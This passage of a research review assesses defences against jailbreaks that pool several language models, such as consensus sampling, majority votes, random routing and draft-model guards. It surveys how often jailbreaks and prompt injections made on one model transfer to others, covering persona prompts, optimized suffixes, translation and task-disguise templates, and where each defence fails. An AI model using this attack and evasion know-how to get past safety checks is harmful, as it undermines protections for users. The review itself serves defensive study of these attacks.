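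Suppose model 1 chooses a dash over a comma 60% of the time and model 2 does so 40% of the time, independently at each place where either would work. With one such place, their overlap is 0.8. With 100 places it is about 0.04, and with 1,000 it is below one in a billion. At an overlap of 0.04, a pool with one hostile member could need more than 200 rounds to keep abstention under 1%, and each round requires a full answer from one model and a calculation by all the others. At one in a billion, the system would abstain on harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

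Real models may not be this bad, because a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. Once an answer has used dashes for a page, both models may be more likely to keep using them. But the evidence so far is discouraging. Kalai and colleagues built on a 2023 method by Vyas, Kakade and Barak for keeping copyrighted text out of generated answers. Experiments with that method found little overlap even between language models trained in the same way.

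They suggest several ways to increase overlap:

- Use the rule for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas, where models can agree exactly.
- Run one model under several different system instructions, each written to block certain harms.
- Let a small, less capable model write the answer, with short hints from large models, and perhaps have the large models check the result.
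- Train the large models to stay close to the small one's distribution.
- Multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, which makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L.

For jailbreaks, some of these remedies work against the purpose of having a pool. Running one model under several instructions gives plenty of overlap, but the copies probably share most of their jailbreaks. Kalai and colleagues expect models from different groups and methods to fail more independently, but those models have the least overlap. Yes-or-no decisions avoid the problem of length, but the worked example is in effect such a decision, and a jailbreak that broke two of its three models defeated the rule.

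The method also needs every member's output probabilities, and these must be reported correctly because the proof doesn't cover a member that misreports them. A company that rents models through an online interface often can't get these probabilities. Kalai and colleagues cite the 2023 overlap experiments as their evidence from language models, but those experiments did not test consensus sampling itself.

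### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that a service that keeps abstaining is of little use for medical questions or programming. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, first released in December 2025, always gives an answer.

The first R rounds are the same as in consensus sampling, except that the system keeps the rejected candidates and their acceptance probabilities. If it rejects all R, it enters the trace phase. It shortlists up to s candidates that came closest to acceptance, sums the k − s highest probabilities that members assign to each, and returns the candidate with the largest total. Using only the highest probabilities is meant to stop hostile members from blocking a good answer by giving it a probability near zero, as model 3 does to refusals in the worked example.

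The price is an extra term in the risk bound:

P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest members) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns an unsafe answer, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* gives no useful upper bound on it. The extra term shrinks with (1 − Z)^R, which is exactly the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, so the term is small only when the original rule would rarely have abstained. Cui and colleagues argue that the term becomes negligible as R grows, but it is large when overlap is low, which is the case the new method is supposed to fix.

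In the worked example with one fully broken model, a one-round system returns whatever candidate it draws, so it is equivalent to the uniform router and complies 43% of the time. With two rounds it complies 39% of the time, while ordinary consensus sampling gives a harmful answer to 22% of queries and abstains on another 20%. The trace phase favours the harmful candidate here because model 3 gives it a probability of 1, while no model gives a refusal more than 0.9. With ten rounds, both methods comply about 27% of the time. On harmless questions the new method would do better, since an abstention there is a failure.

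Cui and colleagues ran their tests on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests, using probability distributions built from the outputs of three Qwen models. They simulated the unsafe members by distorting the safe members' distributions. An answer counted towards the "safe rate" if a safe member had written it, and nobody judged whether the text was harmful.

When fewer than half of the members were unsafe, the average safe rate was 82.9% for the new method and 20.4% for consensus sampling. Most of this gap comes from abstention, since consensus sampling abstained 71.8% of the time and every abstention counted against it. Of the answers it gave, roughly 72% came from safe members, which is much closer to 82.9%. The 71.8% abstention rate also means that the new method entered the trace phase on a large majority of queries, so the extra term in its bound was substantial in these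 tests.

The new method did clearly better when the unsafe members colluded, with a safe rate of 67.9% against 1.5% for consensus sampling. Even among the answers that consensus sampling gave, fewer than one in ten came from a safe member. These results come from a simulated pool with hostile members and have little bearing on shared jailbreaks, because a jailbreak makes a normally safe member write the harmful answer, and that answer would still count toward the safe rate.

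Cui and colleagues also describe a feedback version. If someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, then for similar tasks the system stops using the member that gave that answer the highest probability. In their simulations, this picked out an unsafe member about 90% of the time. For services without access to probabilities, they suggest having each model score every candidate instead. These scores are self-reported, though, and a jailbreak in the candidate or the prompt might influence them too.

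### A majority that keeps its verdict

A majority vote on verdicts has a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026), considers an odd number k of models that each return a verdict from a fixed list, such as "harmful" or "harmless". If at least (k + 1)/2 of the models give the same verdict c on an input x and keep it on every input within a small distance of x, for example those that differ by a few characters, then the majority vote is also c on all of these inputs.

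The theorem follows directly because those models already form a majority and none of them changes its vote. It doesn't require independent errors, but it does require the stable models to agree with each other. If two of three models are stable but one always labels the answer "harmful" and the other always labels it "harmless", the third decides the vote, and an attacker who can change its verdict controls the outcome. The theorem also doesn't show that c is correct, because its conditions are met even when the stable majority labels a harmful answer harmless.

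Maloyan adds a corollary from the Condorcet jury theorem. If each model is right with probability above one half and the models err independently, the accuracy of the vote approaches 100% as the committee grows. Maloyan calls independence an idealization and notes that accuracy alone does not show that the vote resists attacks. In the thesis's tests, fewer attacks succeeded against committees of varied judge models than against the most vulnerable single judge, so voting can help even where the proof does not apply.

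The bigger difficulty with jailbreaks is that the guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood around each prompt. Maloyan states, about a related bound in the thesis, that jailbreaks fall outside the neighbourhood because they change a prompt by far more than a few characters. The proof of the voting theorem doesn't require a small distance, so the neighbourhood could include every possible wording of a harmful request. But the guarantee would then require a majority of the models to refuse every wording, and a single prompt that breaks most of the pool would violate that condition.

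## Tests of whether a jailbreak for one model works on others

A majority vote, a veto and consensus sampling all fail when one prompt breaks enough members of the pool, so their value depends on how common such prompts are. Most of the evidence comes from transfer tests, in which researchers take jailbreaks from a source model and try them unchanged on target models. Published success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of the variation comes from the type of jailbreak, how closely the two models are related, and how old the target is.

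### The 2023 suffixes

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the first wide test of optimized jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They introduced the search, described earlier, that uses a model's weights to find a gibberish-like string to add to a request. They ran it on two open chat models at once, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, to find one suffix that would make both comply with 25 harmful requests. They did this twice from different random starts, then added two more open models, Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, in a third run.

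They then added the finished suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and sent them to five commercial models. An attack counted as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, and people judged the unclear cases. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
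| Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row adds a fourth suffix to the other three, so it describes an attacker with four tries. The PaLM 2 figures also favor the attacker, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from that model and counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the GPT and Claude models gave one answer each. The paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly higher than the figures in its table.

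Against the suffix made on all four open models, a router that split its traffic evenly over the five commercial models would have an attack success rate of 30.4%, the mean of their individual rates. Claude 2 alone would have a rate of 1.8%. If any of the five could veto an answer, at most 1.8% of the attacks would succeed. The rates show only that a majority vote would fail on somewhere between none and 51% of the requests, depending on how often the suffix worked for the same requests on different models.

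Zou and colleagues attributed part of the pattern to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it roughly a distilled copy (a model trained on another model's output). Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models, so the high rate on GPT-3.5 was perhaps to be expected. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4.

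"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" gives mixed evidence that attack suffixes transfer better when one model has been trained on another's output. Suffixes made on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred better than suffixes from other sources, but that result is an average over several commercial models, so it doesn't show how well they worked on Claude itself. Suffixes made on Vicuna worked on PaLM 2 almost as often as on GPT-3.5, though with eight tries, even though Vicuna wasn't trained on PaLM 2's output. The paper also suggests that a content filter in Claude's chat interface may have lowered the attacks' success rate on Claude. Comparisons between commercial products are therefore a weak test of the idea.

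### Suffixes and pictures that did not transfer

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared nine kinds of attack under the same conditions in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later renamed *JailbreakRadar*. They made jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B for 160 forbidden questions and tried them on seven other models, with one answer per prompt. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with human labels on about 95% of the 640 that were checked. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the attacks.

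| Jailbreak made on Vicuna | ChatGLM3 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template plus a searched suffix | 82 | 21 | 36 | 35 | 99 | 71 | 75 |
| Evolved from human-written prompts | 87 | 39 | 30 | 29 | 58 | 34 | 82 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 56 | 34 | 35 | 30 | 73 | 63 | 73 |
| Optimized suffix, as in 2023 | 39 | 33 | 27 | 29 | 44 | 36 | 27 |
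| Average of all nine attacks | 58 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 55 | 44 | 52 |
| Question alone | 38 | 31 | 39 | 39 | 44 | 38 | 47 |

The last row changes how to interpret the others. The 2023 type of suffix worked on 87% of the questions on Vicuna itself but averaged 34% on the other models, less than the 39% for the question with no jailbreak. On all three Llama models, the average transferred jailbreak did worse than the bare question. Chu and colleagues suggest these models may react to the odd form of jailbreak prompts as well as to harmful content.

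The averages understate transfer, however, because the models answered many of the questions without any jailbreak. They answered plain questions about political activities 84% of the time, so a jailbreak could add little. For questions about illegal activities, transferred jailbreaks raised the rate from 3% to 24%.

Results vary widely between targets. The template attack worked on 99% of questions for GPT-3.5 and 21% for Llama 2. A table with only one of these targets would suggest that jailbreaks transfer either almost perfectly or hardly at all.

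In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the 2023 suffix search by Zou and colleagues with the same groups of source models. They made three suffixes for each group and tried them on 13 open models. They classified the answers with Llama-Guard, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, and reported how much adding a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers above the rate for the bare request. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

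Those last three models are among the six of the 13 whose safety training was based on preferences between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suffixes made on these six didn't transfer consistently either. Suffixes for Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and the other way round. But the search often failed on the source model too. Suffixes made on Llama2-13B-Chat added an average of only 4 percentage points there, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and they do not claim that no suffix can transfer to such models.

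Models with only supervised fine-tuning were much easier to jailbreak, even when they rarely gave harmful answers to plain requests. Meade and colleagues made such a model by fine-tuning Llama 2 on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. It gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests, compared with 1% for Starling-7B-β, but the suffix search broke it faster and more often. An operator who chose models for the pool by how well they refuse plain requests could therefore pick one that is easy to jailbreak.

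Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested models that accept pictures as well as text. They altered a picture until it made a model comply with many different harmful requests, then showed the same picture to other models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. Across more than 40 open models, the picture always jailbroke the model it was made on and almost never any other. Sharing a language model or an image-processing component made no difference. Making the picture on eight models at once didn't help it jailbreak a ninth.

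It did break all eight, though, and the search took about as many steps as for a single model. An attacker with the models' weights could break a pool of all eight with one picture, even if every member had a veto. A defender looking only at the transfer results would miss this, because they suggest that the models fail on different inputs and would make a very good pool. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack succeeded in the same way against three image classifiers that also had low transfer between them.

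Finding one text suffix that works on several chat models seems harder than finding one image that does, since a picture allows much finer changes than a string of words. When Meade and colleagues searched for suffixes against Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat together, two out of three failed on both models.

Schaeffer and colleagues did find transfer between very closely related models. When two models began from identical components and the second differed only in having more training data, the jailbreak image raised the second model's harm score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source model. Further training weakened the effect. Using eight close relatives of the target as sources brought the score near its maximum.

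### Why transfer fails, and what raises it

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue that optimized jailbreaks overfit to details of the source model that other models don't share. They asked a model to predict the intent behind a request, then deleted parts of the request one at a time and measured each part's share of influence by how much the prediction changed.

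In Lin and colleagues' main example, a plain harmful request, the words that reveal the harm have most of the influence on the intent predicted by Llama-2-7B-Chat, the source model. When an optimized suffix follows the request, the suffix has 63% of the influence and the model complies. On Llama-2-13B-Chat the same suffix has only 35%, the revealing words regain influence, and the model refuses. The influence of a longer jailbreak written by a language model drops similarly, from 67% to 43%. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its influence to 40% even on the source model, which suggests that the suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens in one particular model. The link to refusal is less certain, because influence on predicted intent may not decide whether a model complies.

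Zou and colleagues saw overfitting when they searched for a suffix against four models. The suffix's success rate on commercial models rose for the first half of the run and then fell, even though it still scored well on the source models.

Lin and colleagues propose rewording the request itself instead of adding a long string to it, and they report that this transfers better to commercial models. Chu and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from their transfer table, suggesting that transfer often depends more on meaning than on particular tokens. Three of the nine attacks start from human-written jailbreaks. Two of these were among the best at transferring, but the third averaged only 36%, less than the bare question. Chu and colleagues think the best one did well because its starting text works on many models.

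Searching against several source models at once can also raise transfer, but not reliably. In the 2023 results, adding the two Guanaco models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and on GPT-3.5 from 34.3% to 47.4%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. Joining three suffixes raised the GPT-3.5 rate to 79.6%, but GPT-4 often couldn't understand the longer string and asked what the user meant. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, extra source models helped only when they closely resembled the target.

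Which source models an attacker uses may matter more than how many. *SALSA* (2026) describes a program that learns to write new suffixes from examples made on three model families, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. An earlier program of this kind had sharply different success on GPT-4o depending on which models its examples came from. *SALSA* presents its own results as evidence that optimized suffixes share some structure across models. If so, a defender can rely less on suffixes overfitting to their source models, because an attacker could learn only the shared structure.

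### Prompts that people write

Hand-written jailbreaks are perhaps the most natural test of transfer, because people who share them online want them to work for as many users as possible. Chu and colleagues took three with the most votes on a website that collected them and tried each on eight models. The strongest, which gives the model a persona to play, succeeded on 99% of questions for Vicuna and GPT-3.5, 93% for ChatGLM3, 88% for PaLM 2, 62% for GPT-4, 13% for Llama 2, and none for Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

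When success rates are this high, a transfer table shows the minimum rate at which the models fail together. A prompt that works on 99%, 99% and 88% of questions for three models must work on all three for at least 86% of the questions, however its failures are distributed. A pool of Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 would therefore have let at least 86% of the questions through, even if any member could veto an answer. Adding Llama 3 would have cut this to zero, so Llama 3 would have provided almost all of that pool's protection.

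The results were soon out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tried the same persona prompt on 100 requests, with up to five tries each and a different judge. The prompt still broke Vicuna on every request, but it worked on only 2% for GPT-3.5 and on none for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Two other persona prompts worked on 0% or 1% of requests for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. All three did worse than the bare requests, which worked 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

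Chu and colleagues may have observed the change as it happened. They repeated their tests every two weeks, and in mid-February 2024, when OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version, most of the human-written prompts stopped working. Attacks in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt lost much less of their effectiveness.

Other fixed templates still worked on newer models. The strongest in *CASCADE* disguise the harmful request as another task, such as completing code. With up to 36 tries, the two best worked on 97% to 100% of requests for Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and on 60% and 24% for Claude Sonnet 4. With the same number of tries and no template, 8% of requests worked on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4. A request counted as a success if any variant of the template worked on any try. Different wordings may therefore have worked on different models, in which case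 a veto could have stopped some of these attacks.

A few weaknesses are specific to certain models. When Chu and colleagues translated the questions into Zulu, the success rate was 79% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4 but between 1% and 21% on the other six models. They attribute this to the two OpenAI models understanding more languages. Such differences might give some protection to a pool that mixes large and small models, although a small model that can't follow a harmful question in Zulu probably can't answer a harmless one either.

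Public red-teaming competitions, in which anyone may try to break a set of models, provide many more human-written attacks. Recent ones have mostly targeted AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act for a user. In some, participants use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user has done nothing wrong, but models may share weaknesses to prompt injection too.

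*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition whose organizers replayed the successful attacks on each model against every other model. The attacks worked best on the models they came from, but many also worked on others. Attacks found on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred most, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were the easiest targets. The paper warns of correlated failures across AI systems. The transfer results could arise because a prompt that can break a resistant model may break most others as well.

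*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a 2026 competition in which most models faced between 130 and 160 participants. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. This is a problem for a random router because its users can keep trying.

The paper also explains why its transfer figures may be too high. Participants could switch between anonymous models at any time and adapt a strategy that worked on one model for the next. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes. Replaying an unchanged prompt, as in 2025, measures transfer more cleanly, but an attacker facing a real pool would adapt their prompts too.

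Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, now runs a recurring prompt-injection competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and names the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners.

### Results on newer models

Jailbreak suffixes made on small open models now rarely work on recent commercial models. Attacks that rely on the meaning of the prompt transfer more often, and jailbreaks still commonly transfer between models in the same family.

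*TAO-Attack* (2026) improves on the 2023 search. Its suffix, made on Vicuna-7B, worked on 82% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that seven earlier attacks had success rates between 4% and 43% on GPT-4.1 and 0% on GPT-5. The paper's own attack, which targets an answer's meaning more than its exact wording, reached 46.67% on GPT-4.1 and 18.67% on GPT-5.

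*JailBound* (2026) reports an average success rate of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for jailbreaks made on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from another developer. Several open models outside the Qwen family were much easier to break. The paper notes that commercial services may also run filters around the model, so a low rate may reflect the filter more than the model. For an operator who rents models online, the relevant rate is the one for the model and filter together. An operator who runs open models would have to supply their own filters.

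The highest recent transfer rates come from attacks that use whole conversations. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 attacks that had received the top harm score on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them word for word on GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two of these three targets are closed models from OpenAI itself, but the attacks transferred at high rates overall. Among open models, transfer depended on which model was the source and which was the target, and attacks from larger models transferred better.

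Jailbreaks transfer more easily between models of different sizes when the models belong to the same family. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tests a method that chooses among existing jailbreaks by trying them on a stand-in model. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 as the stand-in, the chosen jailbreaks worked on the 27-billion-parameter version about 82% of the time. The method also carried over between providers, for example between Qwen2.5-72B and the small Gemma model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) shows that some jailbreaks transfer even to tiny draft models.

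Prompt injection follows a similar pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes made on Qwen3-4B against seven other models, counting only cases in which the suffix had worked on Qwen3-4B. The suffixes succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, falling to between 22% and 30% on the largest versions. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a suffix designed to work across many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

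Pools that draw several sizes or versions from one family are the easiest to assemble, and they are therefore also the most likely to share weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) supports this, since the reliable jailbreaks in its tests transferred least often to models with a different base model.

Newer work on images makes the 2024 failures look less conclusive. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares methods that alter an image so that models mistake its content, which is easier than making a model comply with harmful requests. One earlier method it tested succeeded on 39.5% of images for GPT-4o, 5.5% for GPT-5.4, 11.1% for Gemini 3.1 and 23.5% for Claude 4.7. Newer models were not always harder to fool, since the method succeeded slightly less often on Claude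 4.6 (21.5%) than on Claude 4.7.

### What a transfer table can show about a pool

A high transfer rate is strong evidence against a pool, because it shows that an attacker can easily find prompts that break several members. A low rate is much weaker evidence in a pool's favour, because an attacker needs only one prompt that transfers.

Low transfer can also hide correlated failure. Most transfer tests use only prompts that worked on the source model, so they measure the target's failure rate on those prompts alone. Judging correlation also requires the target's failure rate on prompts that failed on the source. Suppose prompts that broke model A break model B 30% of the time. If B fails on 30% of all prompts, the two fail independently. If each model instead fails on only 5% of all prompts, the same 30% transfer rate gives a correlation r of about 0.26, and a veto lets through six times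 as many attacks as it would under independence.

Transfer rates also depend on which prompts are tested. *ContextualJailbreak* replayed only 40 attacks with the top harm score, which makes sense for showing that some attacks transfer. The resulting rates don't describe jailbreaks in general, since weaker prompts from the same search would probably have transferred less often.

Many tests also collect only one answer per prompt. A prompt that breaks the target one time in five looks like a failure in four out of five such tests, but an attacker can resend it. Using single answers can also make two models look less alike than they are. If every prompt in a set has a 50% chance of breaking a model, an exact copy of that model would show a transfer rate of only 50%.

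The studies above also used different judges, including Llama-Guard, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in one study each. Meade and colleagues describe the 2023 measure as brittle string matching, while Zou and colleagues mention human judgment for some answers. To pick three models with different weaknesses, an operator would need a study that tested all three with the same prompts and judge, and would have to repeat it whenever a provider updated a model.

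The largest gap in these tests is that nobody adapted the attacks to the target model, and doing so can make them much more successful. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections, moving from easier targets to harder ones. Before training on GPT-5.6-Terra, this attacker succeeded against it on 6.1% of tasks within ten attempts. After training on it, the rate rose to 45.0%.

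They then tried the trained attacker on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model of that family, without further training, and its success rate within ten attempts was 7.3%. That is close to its rate on GPT-5.6-Terra before it had trained on that model, so the gap between 45.0% on Terra after training and 7.3% on Sol is not good evidence that the two models have different weaknesses and would work well together in a pool. The researchers lacked the budget to train against GPT-5.6-Sol and say only that the attacker could probably improve there too. To test a pool in the same way, they would have to train the attacker on the pool's combined answers.

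## Tests of random routing and of answer pools

Very few researchers have built a pool of chat models as a defense and then attacked it. The earliest test of random choice among chat models seems to be in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, a 2023 paper that brought moving target defense to language models with an eight-model system. Its abstract reports that attack success fell from 37.5% to 0%, but its figures suggest that random choice contributed almost nothing to the drop.

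### Eight chatbots and a filter

The system sends every query to all eight models: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, Google Bard, a model from Anthropic, and four versions of Llama 2, two of which are the same 7-billion-parameter model on different hosting services. To score the answers, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers to recognize refusals, and they use the language model BERT to measure how closely an answer relates to the question. A toxicity score comes from Perspective, a public service for detecting abusive text. The system combines the refusal and relevance results into a quality score and subtracts the toxicity score times a weight. It drops every answer whose final score is below a threshold and returns one of the others at random.

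They tested this on four adversarial prompts. Three add different gibberish-like suffixes to the same harmful request, and the fourth hides a request in a word game. They classified each answer as harmful, a refusal or useful. Each of the eight models counts for 12.5%, so the published percentages can be converted into numbers of models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those numbers.

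| Prompt | Harmful | Refusal | Useful | Harmful rate of a uniform router | Same, after discarding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 37.5% | 43% |
| All four | 5 | 12 | 15 | 15.6% | 22% |

A random router over these models, with no filter, would have given a harmful answer 15.6% of the time on average and 37.5% of the time on the fourth prompt. The 37.5% in the abstract is therefore the rate for random routing alone on the worst prompt, and the filter accounts for the whole drop from 37.5% to zero.

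The filter discards refusals, which without the toxicity score would have raised the harmful rate from 15.6% to 22%. A harmful answer that is fluent and on topic also earns a high quality score, so only the toxicity score counts against it. Perspective detects abusive language, and a calm set of dangerous instructions may contain none. Chen and colleagues do not publish the toxicity weight or the threshold, and their algorithm does not specify what to do when no answer passes.

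The eight models gave only five harmful answers in total, so at least three of them gave none. Any of those models could have matched the 0% alone, with an eighth of the calls. The table doesn't show which models they were, or whether the same model failed on prompts 1 and 3, so it isn't enough to calculate how correlated the failures were.

The pool made the system more helpful. For every prompt, at least three models gave a useful answer, so the filter always had one to return. A single model drawn at random would have given a useful answer only 47% of the time, even with a perfect filter.

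Four prompts are also far too few to show that a defense works. If the system answered each prompt once, a defense that fails half the time would still have a 6% chance of stopping all four. The prompts came from earlier work, and nobody searched for one that gets past the filter. Half of the models in the pool came from one family. In preliminary experiments by Maloyan, committees of judge models from a single family reduced attack success much less than mixed committees did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more commercial models and more attacks.

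### Randomizing one model

Running eight models for each query takes a lot of compute. *FlexLLM*, which shares two of its three authors with the 2023 paper, instead uses one model and changes how it runs. For each request, Chen and colleagues vary the maximum answer length, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), and the sampling settings, which control how often the model picks a less likely next word.

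Before launch, the defense tests every combination of settings on a set of harmful requests and gives each combination a weight. The listed ranges give 3,990 combinations. ChatGPT rewords the system prompt, and the versions that resist attacks are kept. The service then draws settings for each request according to the weights. As printed, the algorithm lowers the weight of settings under which the model refused, although a jailbreak defense should favour them. This may be a mistake in the write-up, since the defense did lower attack success.

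The tests covered five open models and four kinds of attack. Guanaco-7B and Falcon-7B resisted all four without any defense, and Llama 2 and Vicuna resisted most, so a defense could help much only on Dolphin, a Llama 2 model without the usual safety restrictions. With the defense, the average attack success rate on Dolphin fell from 33% to 15%. The attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt still succeeded 32% of the time, down from 56%.

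A second experiment is more useful here because it separates the effect of random choice from that of the rest of the defense. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four attacks.

| Model | One fixed setting | Settings drawn at random | Full defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5 | 49 | 14.5 |
| Vicuna | 11.5 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Falcon | 10.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Guanaco | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
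| Llama 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Random settings did about as well as one fixed setting on four of the models and better on Falcon. Most of the improvement on the other models came with the full defense, which chooses its settings and system prompts in advance. The experiment didn't test the best settings held fixed, so it can't show whether randomness helps once the settings are good.

The evidence on adaptive attackers is weak. Chen and colleagues report that attack success on Dolphin stayed the same when attackers also searched for the sampling settings that make the model easiest to break. But the four attack success rates against the defense appear in the same order in two tables that list the attacks in different orders, so at least one table is probably wrong. For example, the prompt-rewriting attack has a success rate of 32% in one table and 16% in the other. Chen and colleagues also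 tested an attacker who tells the model not to say "I'm sorry", the phrase the setup stage relies on to recognize refusals. This attacker never succeeded on Llama 2, but the two attacks used in the test had also failed every time on that model without the defense.

Changing a model's settings doesn't change its weights, so most of its weaknesses remain. A jailbreak prompt that works on Dolphin under most settings will keep working even if the service changes the settings at random. Separately trained models, by contrast, may fail on different prompts.

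### Small models as an early warning

Jailbreaks that transfer between models weaken a pool, but a defender can also use this transfer to detect attacks. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai and colleagues put a small "draft" model in front of a large one. The draft model has 125 or 135 million parameters, while the large models have up to 72 billion. The draft model answers each prompt 20 times, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard 2 checks each draft together with the prompt. If it flags more than 15% of the drafts (at least four of the 20), the service refuses. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model. The user never sees the drafts.

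When jailbreaks transfer between the two models, this defense becomes more reliable, although a veto becomes weaker. A jailbreak gets through only if it breaks the large model while the small model's drafts still look safe. Suppose each model fails on 20% of prompts and the guard recognizes every unsafe draft. If the correlation r between their failures is 0, 16% of all prompts break only the large model. That share falls to 8% at r = 0.5 and 3.2% at r = 0.8. Over the same range, the share that gets past a veto rises from 4% to 16.8%.

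Cai and colleagues measured this transfer with about 30,000 jailbreak prompts for 50 harmful requests, made on three large models. Searched suffixes transferred well, at rates up to 88% for some pairs of models. Prompts evolved by AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm, reached at most 53% and mostly stayed under 20%. The defense does not need every jailbreak to transfer fully, because harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft, so even a few unsafe drafts among the 20 are a warning.

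They compared the design with LlamaGuard 2 used in two ordinary ways, measuring the share of jailbreaks that each guard let through. With the better draft model, the share was 32.4% lower on average than when LlamaGuard read only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for suffixes found by search but only 7.74% for AutoDAN prompts. The share was 17.4% lower on average than when LlamaGuard read the large model's finished answer. The standard deviation of that reduction was 44.65%, so the drafts probably did worse in some cases.

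Reading the drafts is much faster than reading the finished answer. Catching an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the full answer took 8.8 seconds on one large model and more than 334 on another. The service let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as LlamaGuard reading the prompt alone. An appendix lists this accuracy as reaching 95% at a threshold of 20%, which seems inconsistent with 98% at the stricter threshold of 15%.

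The design fails on AutoDAN prompts because they often suit one large model closely and don't work on the tiny one, so the drafts look harmless. Transfer was also generally lower for fraud, illegal drugs and cyberbullying than for hacking and violence. A jailbreak that demands more skill than the tiny model has, such as one in a language it barely knows, would probably pass too, because the drafts would be nonsense.

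The experiments also don't show how much of the warning comes from the jailbreak rather than from the harmful request itself. One of the two draft models, OPT-125M, is a plain pretrained model that was not trained to refuse, so it may write unsafe drafts just because the request is harmful. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts but not with plain harmful requests. This matters little to an operator who only wants to block harmful requests, but it makes the results weaker evidence about shared jailbreak weaknesses.

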